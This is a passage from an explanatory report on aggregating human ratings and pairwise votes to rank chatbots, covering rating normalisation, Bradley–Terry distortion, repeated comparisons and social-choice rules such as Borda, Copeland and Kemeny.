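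Standardising makes A the winner. It assumes that the choice of model matters equally to everyone, so Omar's 10-point preference for A cancels out Lena's 60-point preference for B. When a person has rated only two models, standardising turns the ratings into a vote, +1 for one model and −1 for the other. The evaluator then loses the information about strength of preference that ratings were meant to provide.

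Whether that is a fault depends on why the evaluator makes the adjustment. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy article, distinguishes three reasons. An evaluator might believe that people's utilities really do have the same spread, might want to stop people with extreme preferences from dominating, or might need some common scale because no true comparison exists. The article tentatively favours equalising the variance, which standardising does, as the best way to give everyone an "equal say". But someone who standardises ratings to estimate how much a population gains must assume that the spreads really are the same, and nothing in the ratings shows that Omar and Lena have the same amount at stake.

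### Making ratings easier to compare

Centring can also create errors when people rate different models. Suppose two people have identical tastes and would rate A at 90, B at 80, C at 70, D at 50 and E at 30. One sees A, B and C, and the other sees C, D and E. After centring, B scores 0, but C gets −10 from the first person and +20 from the second, for an average of +5. C ranks above B, though both people would prefer B. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Robust Sparse Voting* that no reasonable method that adjusts each person's scores separately can always recover even a unanimous ranking when people score different options. PRISM assigned models at random, so in its data this problem mostly adds noise and doesn't favour particular models.

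A better method estimates model quality and rater habits together, using the models that more than one person rated. In the example, both people gave C 70, so the evaluator can infer that they use the scale alike and needn't adjust their scores. Rasch models, a family of methods from educational testing, do this for ordered ratings by estimating how severely each rater scores. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used them to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech, and found that they differed in severity and in how they used the rating scale.

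The simplest precaution is to have everyone rate every model. This prevents differences in offset from affecting the ranking, but not differences in stretch. An evaluator who also wants to compare levels of welfare between groups could add calibration items. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), translation raters scored a common set of items, and the researchers used those scores to adjust the raters' other scores. This is harder with chatbots, because people may really disagree about how good the common responses are. Questions about circles avoid that problem, but Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use carries over from one kind of question to another.

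Another option is to ask people how much money a better response would be worth to them. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five people. Each judgment took about 6% to 10% longer than a simple choice. They then divided each person's values by their standard deviation. This suited their aim of estimating one developer's preferences, but in a study of welfare it would again give everyone equal weight. Without the division, richer people would probably get more weight.

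Ratings can be checked against what users would pay. *PRISM-X* asked participants to rate the four versions of the chatbot and state the most they would pay per week for each. Compared with the ordinary model, the individually trained version scored 5.8 points higher and was worth 43 cents more, the version trained on everyone's ratings scored 4.3 points higher and was worth 33 cents more, and the version with a description of the user scored 3.6 points lower and was worth 22 cents less. Each rating point was worth six to eight cents in all three comparisons, which suggests that average ratings tracked average value fairly well. However, the bids were hypothetical, and individuals were less consistent. Participants would pay the most for the model they rated highest in only 72% of cases.

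Evidence from other surveys suggests that ratings show the direction of a gain more reliably than its size. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found that most people treat the steps on a rating scale as nearly equal. They then recalculated results from more than 80 economics papers, assuming slightly unequal steps. The effects usually kept their sign, but their relative sizes often changed a lot. If model B scores 10 points above model A and model C scores 5 points above A, a buyer can be fairly confident that both are improvements, but the ratings alone don't justify paying twice as much for B's improvement as for C's.

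## Estimating average utility from pairwise votes

Ratings measure utility directly, if roughly, but most preference data consists of votes. Votes can fail to show which of two models has the higher average utility, even when there are many of them, the voters are a perfect sample of the users, and every vote is sincere.

### A majority for the less useful model

Suppose 60% of users value model A at 0.9 and model B at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utilities are

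A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54;

B: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70.

Now let each user vote according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to that user's own utilities:

P(user votes for A) = σ(β × [u(A) − u(B)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The number β is the *choice sharpness*. At β = 0 people vote at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably they vote for the model they value more. With β = 5, someone in the first group votes for A with probability σ(5 × 0.4) = 88.1%, and someone in the second group with probability σ(−5) = 0.7%. A's share of the vote is

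0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 0.7% = 53.1%.

On Arena's scale A would lead by 22 points, although the average user gets more from B.

This happens because σ is steep in the middle and flattens towards 0% and 100%. The second group's preference is two and a half times as strong as the first group's, but it moves that group's votes only 1.3 times as far from an even split (49.3 points, compared with 38.1). The vote share is the average of σ(βL), where L is a user's utility difference between the two models, but the evaluator wants the average of L. If σ were a straight line, the two averages would always favour the same model. For example, if the probability of voting for A were 1/2 + L/2, A would get 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 0% = 42% of the vote and lose.

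Less reliable voters would give a better answer in this example. If everyone always voted for the model they valued more, A would win with 60% of the vote, but at β = 1, B wins with 53.3%. People vote for the model they value less more often when they care little about the difference, so these mistakes carry information about strength of preference. Nobody knows the right β for chatbot users. *Distortion of AI Alignment* suggests one way to think about it. If a user would pick the worst possible option over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is ln 99, or about 4.6. At that value, A would still win, with 52.2%.

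### Why more voters do not help

In a second population, everybody values A at 0.625 and B at 0.6, so A really is the better model. Each person votes for A with probability σ(5 × 0.025), which is also 53.1%.

If each person votes once and the evaluator knows nothing about them, both populations produce a list of independent votes, 53.1% of them for A, so no statistical method can tell the populations apart. Adding a million voters would only make the 53.1% estimate more precise. A second vote from each person would make the populations much easier to distinguish, because 86% of those who voted for B in the first population would do so again, compared with 47% in the second.

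*Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that this problem exists at every level of choice sharpness, and uses a population like the following one to show how bad it can get. About 20% of users value one special model at 1 and the many other models at 0. The remaining 80% value the special model at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With β = 5, every pair of models splits the vote almost exactly 50–50, and a small adjustment to the group sizes makes the split exact. The special model has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but the evaluator can't tell from the votes which model is special and has to guess. With many models, the guess will nearly always be wrong.

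Such a population will not necessarily fit the Bradley–Terry model poorly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a single set of scores can reproduce the votes if and only if the win probabilities match those from a process that draws winning and losing responses independently of each other for each prompt. When no single set of scores fits, more votes bring the evaluator's estimates closer to the best approximation that one set of scores allows, but not to the real win probabilities. In a simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the votes didn't follow the Bradley–Terry formula and 2.8 points when they did.

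Although a poor fit is a warning, scores can fit the votes perfectly and still misrepresent average utility. With only two models, a single scale reproduces any vote share exactly, including the 53.1% for the wrong model. This test also can't detect the special model above, because equal scores fit the votes exactly.

### How much utility a ranking can lose

The *distortion* of a method is a measure of how badly it can do at picking a model. For one population, take the ratio

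highest average utility of any model / average utility of the model that the method picks,

assuming unlimited votes. In the first example the majority picks A, so the ratio is 0.70 / 0.54 = 1.3. The method's distortion is the worst such ratio over all possible populations, and a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

The main results in *Distortion of AI Alignment* use the quantity

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

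| Method | Distortion | At β = 4.6 | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one vote per person and many models | At least D | At least 2.34 | At least 2.53 |
| Maximal lotteries | Exactly D | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| Borda or Bradley–Terry | More than D, at most D² | 2.34 to 5.50 | 2.53 to 6.42 |

Maximal lotteries picks a model at random, with probabilities based on the head-to-head results. The last row groups Bradley–Terry and Borda because their scores rank the models in the same order when the evaluator draws the models in each pair independently. As β grows, the worst case for these two methods is at least about β, which is twice the best that any method can guarantee.

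When β is 5 and a user is nearly indifferent, the probability of a vote for A rises at a rate of 1.25 per unit of utility. Between indifference and the strongest possible preference, it rises by only 0.493 in total. D is the ratio of these two numbers, 2.53, so mild preferences can get up to 2.53 times as much voting power per unit of utility as strong ones.

Bradley–Terry results also depend on which pairs voters see. If some pairs appear much more often than others, the distortion has no upper limit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* raises this as a concern about Arena. Arena's reweighting of pairs should remove most of this risk, but it doesn't correct for the curve.

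These are worst cases built on contrived populations. A guarantee of at least 1/2.34, or 43%, of the best possible average utility is also little help in choosing between two good models, where the usual question is which is slightly better. The results are better read as proof that votes alone can mislead than as an estimate of how much they do. The same caution applies to training, where the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β if the developer also has to keep the model close to its original behaviour. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favourable about a version of the method that limits how high or low the reward scores can go.

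### Asking the same person again

If one vote per person is too few, an evaluator could ask a user to compare the same two models on the same task several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many comparisons are enough. They call one user with one task a *context*. The number needed depends on the gap, the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

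The obvious method is to estimate each user's probability *p* of voting for A from the repeated votes, convert it to a utility difference with

L = (1/β) × ln[p / (1 − p)],

and average the results over all contexts. Someone who votes for A every time would get an infinite L, so the evaluator caps the estimates at −1 and 1, the most that utilities between 0 and 1 allow. The cap causes trouble. When a user's true difference is 1, the cap cuts off the errors above 1 and leaves those below it, so the estimates are too low on average. More users don't reduce this bias. More repeats do, but slowly, and the method can need a number of repeats proportional to 1/gap². Halving the gap then means asking each person four times as often.

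Aiyer and Shao describe three better methods, for which the number of repeats grows only as log(1/gap), so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate. For any fixed number of repeats, two populations can differ in average utility and still give identical data, as the two populations above did for one vote. But the largest such difference shrinks exponentially as the number of repeats grows.

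Two of the three methods rely on writing the utility difference as an endless sum. With q = 1 − p,

L = (1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …].

In this sum, p² is the probability that A wins two votes in a row, p³ that it wins three in a row, and so on, so the evaluator can estimate each term without knowing *p*. The estimate of the third term is +1/3 if A won all of the first three votes, −1/3 if B won all three, and 0 otherwise. With a single vote, the evaluator can estimate only the first term. In the 53.1% example, the running total over both groups favours A for the first nine terms and B from the tenth onwards.

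One method asks everyone the same number of times, *d*. If A wins *W* of the votes, the estimate is

(1/β) × [H(W) − H(d − W)], where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

On average, this equals the first *d* terms of the sum. The other method, named after Russian roulette, draws the number of votes at random for each context, so most contexts get one or two votes and a few get many. To make up for the contexts that stop early, the evaluator divides each term by the probability of collecting enough votes to compute it.

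Suppose β = 1 and there is an 80% chance of continuing after each vote. A user votes three times, choosing A, A and then B. The first term is 1, the second is (1/2) / 0.8 = 0.625 and the third is 0, so the estimate is 1.625. This is more than the largest possible true difference, but the evaluator must not trim it to 1, because that would bring back the bias. Estimates for single contexts are very rough, and only their average is informative. Once a user has voted both ways, all later terms are zero, so the evaluator doesn't need to ask that user again.

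Aiyer and Shao prove that the average number of votes per context stays constant however small the gap is. They then compare the methods on artificial users with β = 1. In the hardest setting, about a third of contexts strongly favoured one of two closely matched models and the rest moderately favoured the other. The table shows the smallest number of repeats they tried at which each method would rank all five models correctly given unlimited contexts.

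| Gap | Capped estimates | Same number for everyone | Random number: maximum | Random number: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 4 | 1.84 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 8 | 2.14 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 12 | 2.24 |

The first row shows that even with users this divided, one vote per context was enough when the gap was 0.02 or more.

A second test used Arena's 2025 release. Aiyer and Shao sorted the prompts into 30 clusters, scored the models within each cluster, and used those scores to build artificial utilities for five models, with a gap of 0.005. With the real mix of prompts, one vote per context gave the right order. Repeats became necessary only when Aiyer and Shao shifted the mix most of the way towards one they had designed to make the capped method fail. The capped method then needed 96 repeats, while the random method needed at most 4 and an average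 of 1.84.

This is mildly good news for Arena's ranking, but the test leaves out the most worrying kind of disagreement, which is between people who ask similar questions. It treats them as having the same tastes, and its utilities came from pooled votes.

A method that uses few repeats can still need many votes. On the hardest mix of Arena prompts, with a limit of 32 repeats, the random method found the right order in 9% of simulations with 100,000 contexts, 64% with a million and almost 100% with ten million. Asking everyone 32 times succeeded 60% of the time with 100,000 contexts and almost always with a million, but the latter takes 32 million votes. The capped method's success rate fell to zero as the number of contexts grew, because with more data it produced the wrong order more consistently.

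The average number of repeats also depends on β. For a version of the random method with no upper limit, the average is more than 3.7 at β = 1 and more than 149 at β = 5. When β is high, people almost never vote against their preference, so telling a strong preference from a very strong one takes long runs of votes.

The theory also assumes that repeated votes are independent, but in practice someone who sees the same two responses again will probably remember their first vote and repeat it. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to generate new responses to the same prompt for each vote, and the user would have to read them all.

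### What the evaluator knows about the voters

Arena's early data had fewer than three votes per user, and those were seldom repeats of the same comparison. Information about voters can partly replace repeated votes. Suppose that in the 53.1% example the evaluator knew which group each voter belonged to. The first group's 88.1% converts to a utility difference of 0.4 and the second group's 0.7% to −1. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.16, which correctly favours B even with only one vote per person. The evaluator has to convert each group's vote share to a utility difference before averaging, because averaging the vote shares first gives 53.1% again.

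This works to the extent that people within a group have similar preferences and are equally consistent in voting for the response they prefer. Demographic groups work poorly because they explain little of the variation in preferences. Grouping by language may work better. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that Arena votes were much more uniform within a language than across all languages, and analysts can identify a conversation's language without asking the voter.

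### Assuming that tastes are balanced

Another approach, taken in *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), is to assume that utilities are symmetric around the average. This means that for every user who values one response over another by some amount more than average, another user does so by the same amount less than average. Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. The assumption holds for the bell curves that economists often use to describe varied tastes.

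The 53.1% example does not. Its average utility difference is −0.16, with the first group 0.56 above that average and the second 0.84 below it. The majority mildly prefers A and the minority strongly prefers B, so no method that follows the majority will choose B.

Even if majorities are always right, a Bradley–Terry fit can differ from average utility when it has to cover many responses through shared features, such as length or tone. Aouad and colleagues show that, if the differences in features follow a normal distribution, the usual fit weights each user's tastes by how unpredictable that user's votes are. For a single pair, this unpredictability is p(1 − p), where p is the user's probability of voting for A. It is 0.105 for someone who votes for A 88.1% of the time and 0.0066 for someone who does so 0.7% of the time, so the second user, who has the stronger preference, gets about a sixteenth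 of the first user's weight.

Their *sign estimator* instead finds the scores that agree with the most votes, ignoring how confidently the scores predict each vote. They tested it on 200 "digital twins", language-model imitations of real people based on roughly 500 survey answers each. GPT-4o-mini judged 43,834 pairs of responses on behalf of each twin, and the researchers used these judgments to estimate every twin's utilities. With the usual method, the estimated tastes ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the true average. The sign estimator reduced this to 8%, even though the twins' tastes were not symmetric. It also beat a more complicated method that tracked who cast each vote and sorted the users into types.

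This test used simulated voters, so it shows that the method can work despite some asymmetry, but it doesn't show whether real users are close enough to symmetric. Halving the estimator's error takes about eight times as many votes. The estimator also recovers only the order of average utilities, not their size.

### Timing the vote

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long each person takes to vote. It uses the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, a person's leaning wanders at random but drifts towards the preferred option at a speed equal to the utility difference. The person chooses when the leaning reaches a fixed threshold on either side. The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but strong preferences also produce fast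 decisions. In the 53.1% example, the 40% who strongly prefer B would decide in about half the time the others take.

An evaluator can estimate average utility from one anonymous vote per person by weighting each vote according to its speed, which reduces the distortion to 1. This works only if everyone has the same threshold, meaning they are equally cautious. If older users are more cautious and take longer over every decision, the evaluator will mistake their caution for weak preferences.

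Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They measured how closely the estimated average tastes matched the average of estimates made separately for each person, with 1 as a perfect match. Adding response times raised the score from about 0.993 to 0.998, a small gain because votes alone already scored well.

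Choosing between two chatbot responses can take minutes, most of it spent reading, whereas choosing between two sums of money takes little reading. A long response would slow down people with strong and weak preferences alike. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to allow for the time people spend taking in the options, but nobody can yet test this on chatbot votes because the standard preference datasets don't record how long people take to choose.

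## Choosing a rule that gives one ranking

An evaluator who can't measure utility, or who doubts that average utility is the right goal, can treat the ranking as an election in which the models are the candidates and the users are the voters.

### One population, two winners

Suppose 60% of users rank model A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. Model A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 100%.

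| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 60% | 40% | 0% | A |
| Copeland: number of rivals beaten | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda: average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% | B |
| Bradley–Terry: points relative to A | 0 | 53 | −216 | B |
| Pairwise Rank Centrality: share of time | 43% | 46% | 11% | B |
| Average win rate in the less satisfied group | 0% | 50% | 0% | B |

A is the *Condorcet winner*, the model that a majority prefers to each other model. Condorcet methods always rank such a model first. *Copeland's rule* ranks models by how many rivals each one beats, which puts A first. *Kemeny's rule* picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with voters, counted over pairs of models. The ranking A, B, C has 0.8 disagreements per voter, because 40% of voters rank A below both B and C and so disagree with it on two pairs. B, A, C has 1.0 and B, C, A has 1.2, so Kemeny's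 rule also puts A first.

The Borda score, or average win rate, favours B. Bradley–Terry scores give the same order if voters see every pair equally often. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When all models face the same opponents, a model's predicted wins rise with its score. The fit matches predicted wins to actual wins, so the model with more wins must have the higher score. But the fit predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, when B actually wins 40% of the time.

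Kirk and colleagues converted PRISM's ratings into wins and ties, then ranked the models with *Pairwise Rank Centrality*. In the standard version, the hypothetical user keeps switching between models. At each step, the user considers another model at random and switches to it with a probability equal to its share of the vote against the current one. Beating a popular model therefore counts for more than beating an unpopular one. B's unanimous win over C helps it less than under Borda, because the user rarely uses C, but B still finishes just ahead.

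Average utility could favour either A or B, even if nobody's ranking changes. Suppose the majority rates A, B and C at 80, 75 and 30, and the minority rates them at 20, 85 and 60. B then averages 79 and A 56. If the majority's ratings are instead 80, 40 and 30, and the minority's are 50, 60 and 55, A averages 68 and B 48. A rule that protects the worst-off group would pick the same winners, because B's lowest rating in the first case is 75 and A's is 20, while in the second A's lowest is 50 and B's is 40.

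### Which pairs voters see

Suppose there are 90 votes on A against B, 90 on A against C and only 30 on B against C. Bradley–Terry gives A and B equal scores, and if B against C had fewer than 30 votes, A would rank first. B loses its lead because its best matchup, against C, gets fewer votes than the others. Arena's reweighting of pairs should bring its ranking close to the Borda order, but it can't supply votes on pairs that were never compared.

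Copeland's rule needs only the majority's choice on each pair, so 30 votes would be plenty if everyone prefers B to C. But it takes about 9,600 votes to distinguish a 51% majority from an even split, and Copeland's rule counts that majority as a full win, the same as a 90% one. Since the leading models on Arena would beat each other only 50% to 54% of the time, a Copeland ranking of them would depend heavily on sampling error.

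### Which other models enter

Without C, A would beat B under every rule in the table except the last, under which they would tie. C can't win, since everyone prefers B to it, but including it puts B first under Borda.

A rule satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives* if the order of models A and B depends only on how people rank A against B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, any rule that satisfies independence, respects unanimous preferences and always produces a consistent ranking from any set of voters' rankings must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a practical rule has to let other candidates affect the order to some extent. Condorcet methods limit this effect.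 As long as A beats every rival head-to-head, it stays in first place when other models are added or removed.

Near-copies of a model are common. In November 2026, Arena's top ten included three Gemini 4 models and three versions of Claude Fable 5. Suppose A's maker enters three near-copies of A. Everyone ranks them next to A, and votes between any two of these four models split evenly. A's average win rate falls from 60% to 54%, but B's falls from 70% to 52% because it now loses to four models and beats only one, so A moves into first place. B's maker could respond by entering a slightly worse version of B, which would put B back in front by 60% to 55%.

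Under a rule that counts first choices, near-copies instead hurt each other's chances, because they split their supporters. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, each gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard Bradley–Terry fitting is vulnerable to near-copies, and propose giving less weight to options that resemble others. If the four versions of A together counted as much as B or C alone, B would be first again. But somebody has to decide how to measure resemblance, and the ranking could depend on whether a company's small and large models count as one model or two.

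In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of similarity in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They expected contests between near-copies to be more one-sided than Bradley–Terry predicts. Two versions of a model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the vote depends on the few details that differ, and the better version wins more reliably. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, more than the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

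Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the score gap had to be multiplied by 1.37 to match the votes, which raises a predicted 55% win rate to 57%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Ties were also more common between related models, and the size of the effect for versions depended on how Bakshi and colleagues treated ties.

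These corrections hardly changed the leaderboard. The average model moved 2.2 points and none moved more than 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The finding matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. Such a company should compare the two directly, and Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 decisive votes would be enough to estimate the win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points. They did not test what happens when a company floods the leaderboard with copies of a model, so their result doesn't rule out that kind of manipulation.

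### What each rule guarantees

Social choice theorists compare rules by the *axioms* they satisfy, which are properties that a good rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses the first four in this table. The table's answers assume that each model gets its own score and that the evaluator knows the true vote shares for every pair of models.

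| Axiom | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers X to Y, X ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority consistency: a model that most voters rank first comes first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking matches the majority on every pair, the rule gives that ranking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Winner monotonicity: the winner can't lose by moving up in someone's ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
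| Independence of clones: near-copies don't affect how the other models do | No | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | No | No | No |

The A-B-C example shows that Borda fails both majority axioms, since 60% of users rank A first and the majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C on every pair.

To see Copeland's and Kemeny's rules fail, there has to be a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

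| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so there is no Condorcet winner. Borda puts C first. *Instant runoff* removes the candidate with the fewest first choices and counts again, which eliminates C and elects A. *Ranked pairs* accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it skips A's win over B and elects B.

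Kemeny's rule also picks B here, by overriding that one-vote majority. If three near-copies of A enter, putting B first would override four one-vote majorities. That totals four votes, more than B's three-vote win over C, so Kemeny's rule overrides that win instead and puts C first. Copeland's rule starts with a three-way tie, which a single copy of A would break. Ranked pairs keeps B first however many copies of A there are, because it considers each majority separately.

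The guarantees are weaker for the reward models that developers use in training. These models have to score responses that nobody has judged, so they calculate scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues proved that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the usual fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry, can rank Y above X even if every voter prefers X. The same weights have to suit all the comparisons, and large differences elsewhere can outweigh a small difference that everyone agrees on. Ge and colleagues designed a version of Copeland's rule that meets the first four axioms under this restriction. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead loosens the restriction and examines what is lost by imposing the axioms. A leaderboard doesn't have this problem, because each model on it has its own score.

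### Condorcet methods for AI systems

Researchers have applied these rules to AI systems other than chatbots, often treating each task as a voter. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation with 57 Atari games, where each game's vote is a ranking of the competing programs by score.

Kemeny's rule is difficult to use on a long list because the number of possible rankings grows so quickly. Sixteen models can be ranked in about 21 trillion ways. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate the rule by giving each system a rating, as Bradley–Terry does, but with a different penalty for votes that contradict the ratings. Bradley–Terry's penalty for such a vote keeps growing with the rating gap, while theirs levels off at 1, so the total penalty is close to a count of disagreements. They prove that any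 Condorcet winner gets the highest possible rating. In the A-B-C example, which they present with different letters, their method picks the Condorcet winner and Elo does not.

This penalty makes the best ratings harder to find, because an optimisation program can get stuck on a worse solution. Lanctot and colleagues tested the method on 12,680 sets of votes from elections, sports and other sources. It put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases when there were up to 500 candidates, but in only 56% when there were more. They also used it to predict the results of Diplomacy, a board game with seven players and so 21 pairs of players per game. It got 8.10 pairs wrong on average, compared with 8.34 for Elo, so most of the difficulty came from the data rather than the choice of rule. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) has since used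 the method to rank game-playing algorithms, again treating each game as a voter.

For chatbots, the rules may often agree on the winner. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner among the models it selected from Arena's first data release, even though the votes failed several stricter consistency conditions. This fits the close agreement between rules that Frauen and colleagues found on public Arena votes.

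### Majorities, intensity and minorities

When the rules do disagree, as they do about A and B, the evaluator has to decide what the ranking is for.

The case for A is that most people prefer it to any alternative. If a company deployed B instead, 60% of its users could reasonably complain that they had outvoted everyone else. Majority voting also gives each person equal weight, and nobody has to decide whether one user's 80 means more than another's. When a question has a right answer, a large majority is also very probably right, provided that voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Condorcet proposed choosing the ranking that makes the observed votes most likely on this assumption, which is the ranking that Kemeny's rule gives. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) objects that Condorcet's model uses the same chance of error for every pair, and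 so ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. The argument also doesn't apply to matters of taste, where the 40% who dislike A are not mistaken.

Those who would weigh the intensity of preferences reply that chatbots are deployed to benefit people. If the majority rates A only 5 points above B and the minority rates it 65 points below, B does far more good. But intensity is hard to measure, because votes don't record it, and people use rating scales differently and may exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which two people rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. The average of their honest ratings is 5, but the third person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median would stay at 6 whatever that person reported, but it would also ignore a sincere strong objection. Exaggeration is less of a worry when voters don't know which model they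 are rating and have no stake in the result, as in most paid studies.

Borda is a poor substitute for asking people how much they care. The minority places C between B and A, while the majority places nothing between them, which might mean that the minority cares more. But the number of models between B and A depends on which models companies enter. Ten near-copies of C would make the minority's preference look much stronger, though nobody would feel any differently. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda also tends to favour broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, and note the classic, though less basic, complaint that this rewards blandness.

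The argument for protecting minorities is that the same people may lose every time. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* describes six models that 60% of users rank from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank in reverse. Bradley–Terry puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top, so if users try only the top three, the minority will see only the three models it likes least. The paper also describes a second population with the same vote shares on every pair, but in which everyone's favourite is in the top three. Pairwise vote shares alone therefore don't show whether a ranking shuts out a large minority. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided real votes from Arena by language and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall, did much less well with users of some languages.

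Meeting the majority axioms does not solve this problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulated voters with conflicting preferences and compared ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting with Ge and colleagues' rule. With enough votes, the option each method ranked first left the worse-off group with the same low utility.

But a rule that ranks models only by the average rating of their worst-off group can favor a model that is much worse for most users and only slightly better for a few. Suppose 95% of users rate model X at 90 and model Y at 50, and the other 5% rate X at 45 and Y at 50. Y would rank first, even though 95% of users rate it 40 points lower than X and the other 5% rate it only 5 points higher. The ranking also depends on how the evaluator defines the groups, and the smallest groups have the noisiest averages, so the lowest average may be low only by chance.

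Other rules fall in between, such as *Nash welfare*, which Halpern and colleagues discuss. It multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. If one response gives two people a utility of 2 each and another gives them 3 and 1, the averages are equal, but the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the even split. It too requires information about how strongly people prefer one response to another, which one vote per person can't supply.

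An evaluator can start by calculating both Borda scores and head-to-head majorities from the same votes. If one model leads on both by more than the margin of error, a majority ranking and a compromise ranking will agree on the winner, and the evaluator then only needs to check whether any large group does badly with it. If the two rankings pick different winners, as with A and B, the evaluator should collect ratings from both the majority and the minority. If choosing B over A would lower the majority's ratings by 5 points and raise the minority's by 65, that would be a good reason to choose B. If it would lower the majority's by 40 points and raise the minority's by only 10, the evaluator should choose A.

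## Choosing several models when no single one suits everyone

In the divided population described earlier, 60% of users rank six models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry top three are *a*, *b* and *c*, the three models the minority ranks lowest.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* compares this population with a mixed one of ten equal groups, each with its own ranking. Half of the mixed population likes *a* best, 30% like *b* and 20% like *c*, so the same top three includes everyone's favourite. All ten groups rank *f* fourth, but it still loses to each of the other five models by 60% to 40%, because 60% of users have that model in their top three.

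Since the pairwise vote shares are the same in both populations, they can't show whether *f* is the favourite of 40% of users or of nobody. Two votes from each person would be enough to find out. If everyone compared *f* with *a* and then with *b*, 40% of the divided population would choose *f* both times, but nobody in the mixed population would.

If the population is divided in its preferences, the obvious response is to offer more than one model. The evaluator then has to decide which models to offer and who should get which.

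### A place for every large group

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* borrows a condition called *local stability* from research on electing committees. A set of *k* models is locally stable if, for every model outside the set,

share of users who prefer it to all *k* models in the set ≤ 1/*k*.

The limit is 1/*k* of the population because a population divides into *k* groups of that size, so each group has a claim to one of the *k* places. A ranking is locally stable if, for every *k*, its top *k* models meet the condition.

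In the divided population, 40% of users prefer *f* to both *a* and *b*. This is within the 50% limit for a top two but exceeds the 33% limit for a top three of *a*, *b* and *c*. The top four and top five also fail, with limits of 25% and 20%. Moving *f* up to third place solves the problem for every list length.

Local stability guarantees a group only one place among the chosen models, no matter how large the group is. A stricter condition would give larger groups more places. The paper considers one version of this condition and proves that no fixed procedure can always check it, even if users rank *k* models at a time.

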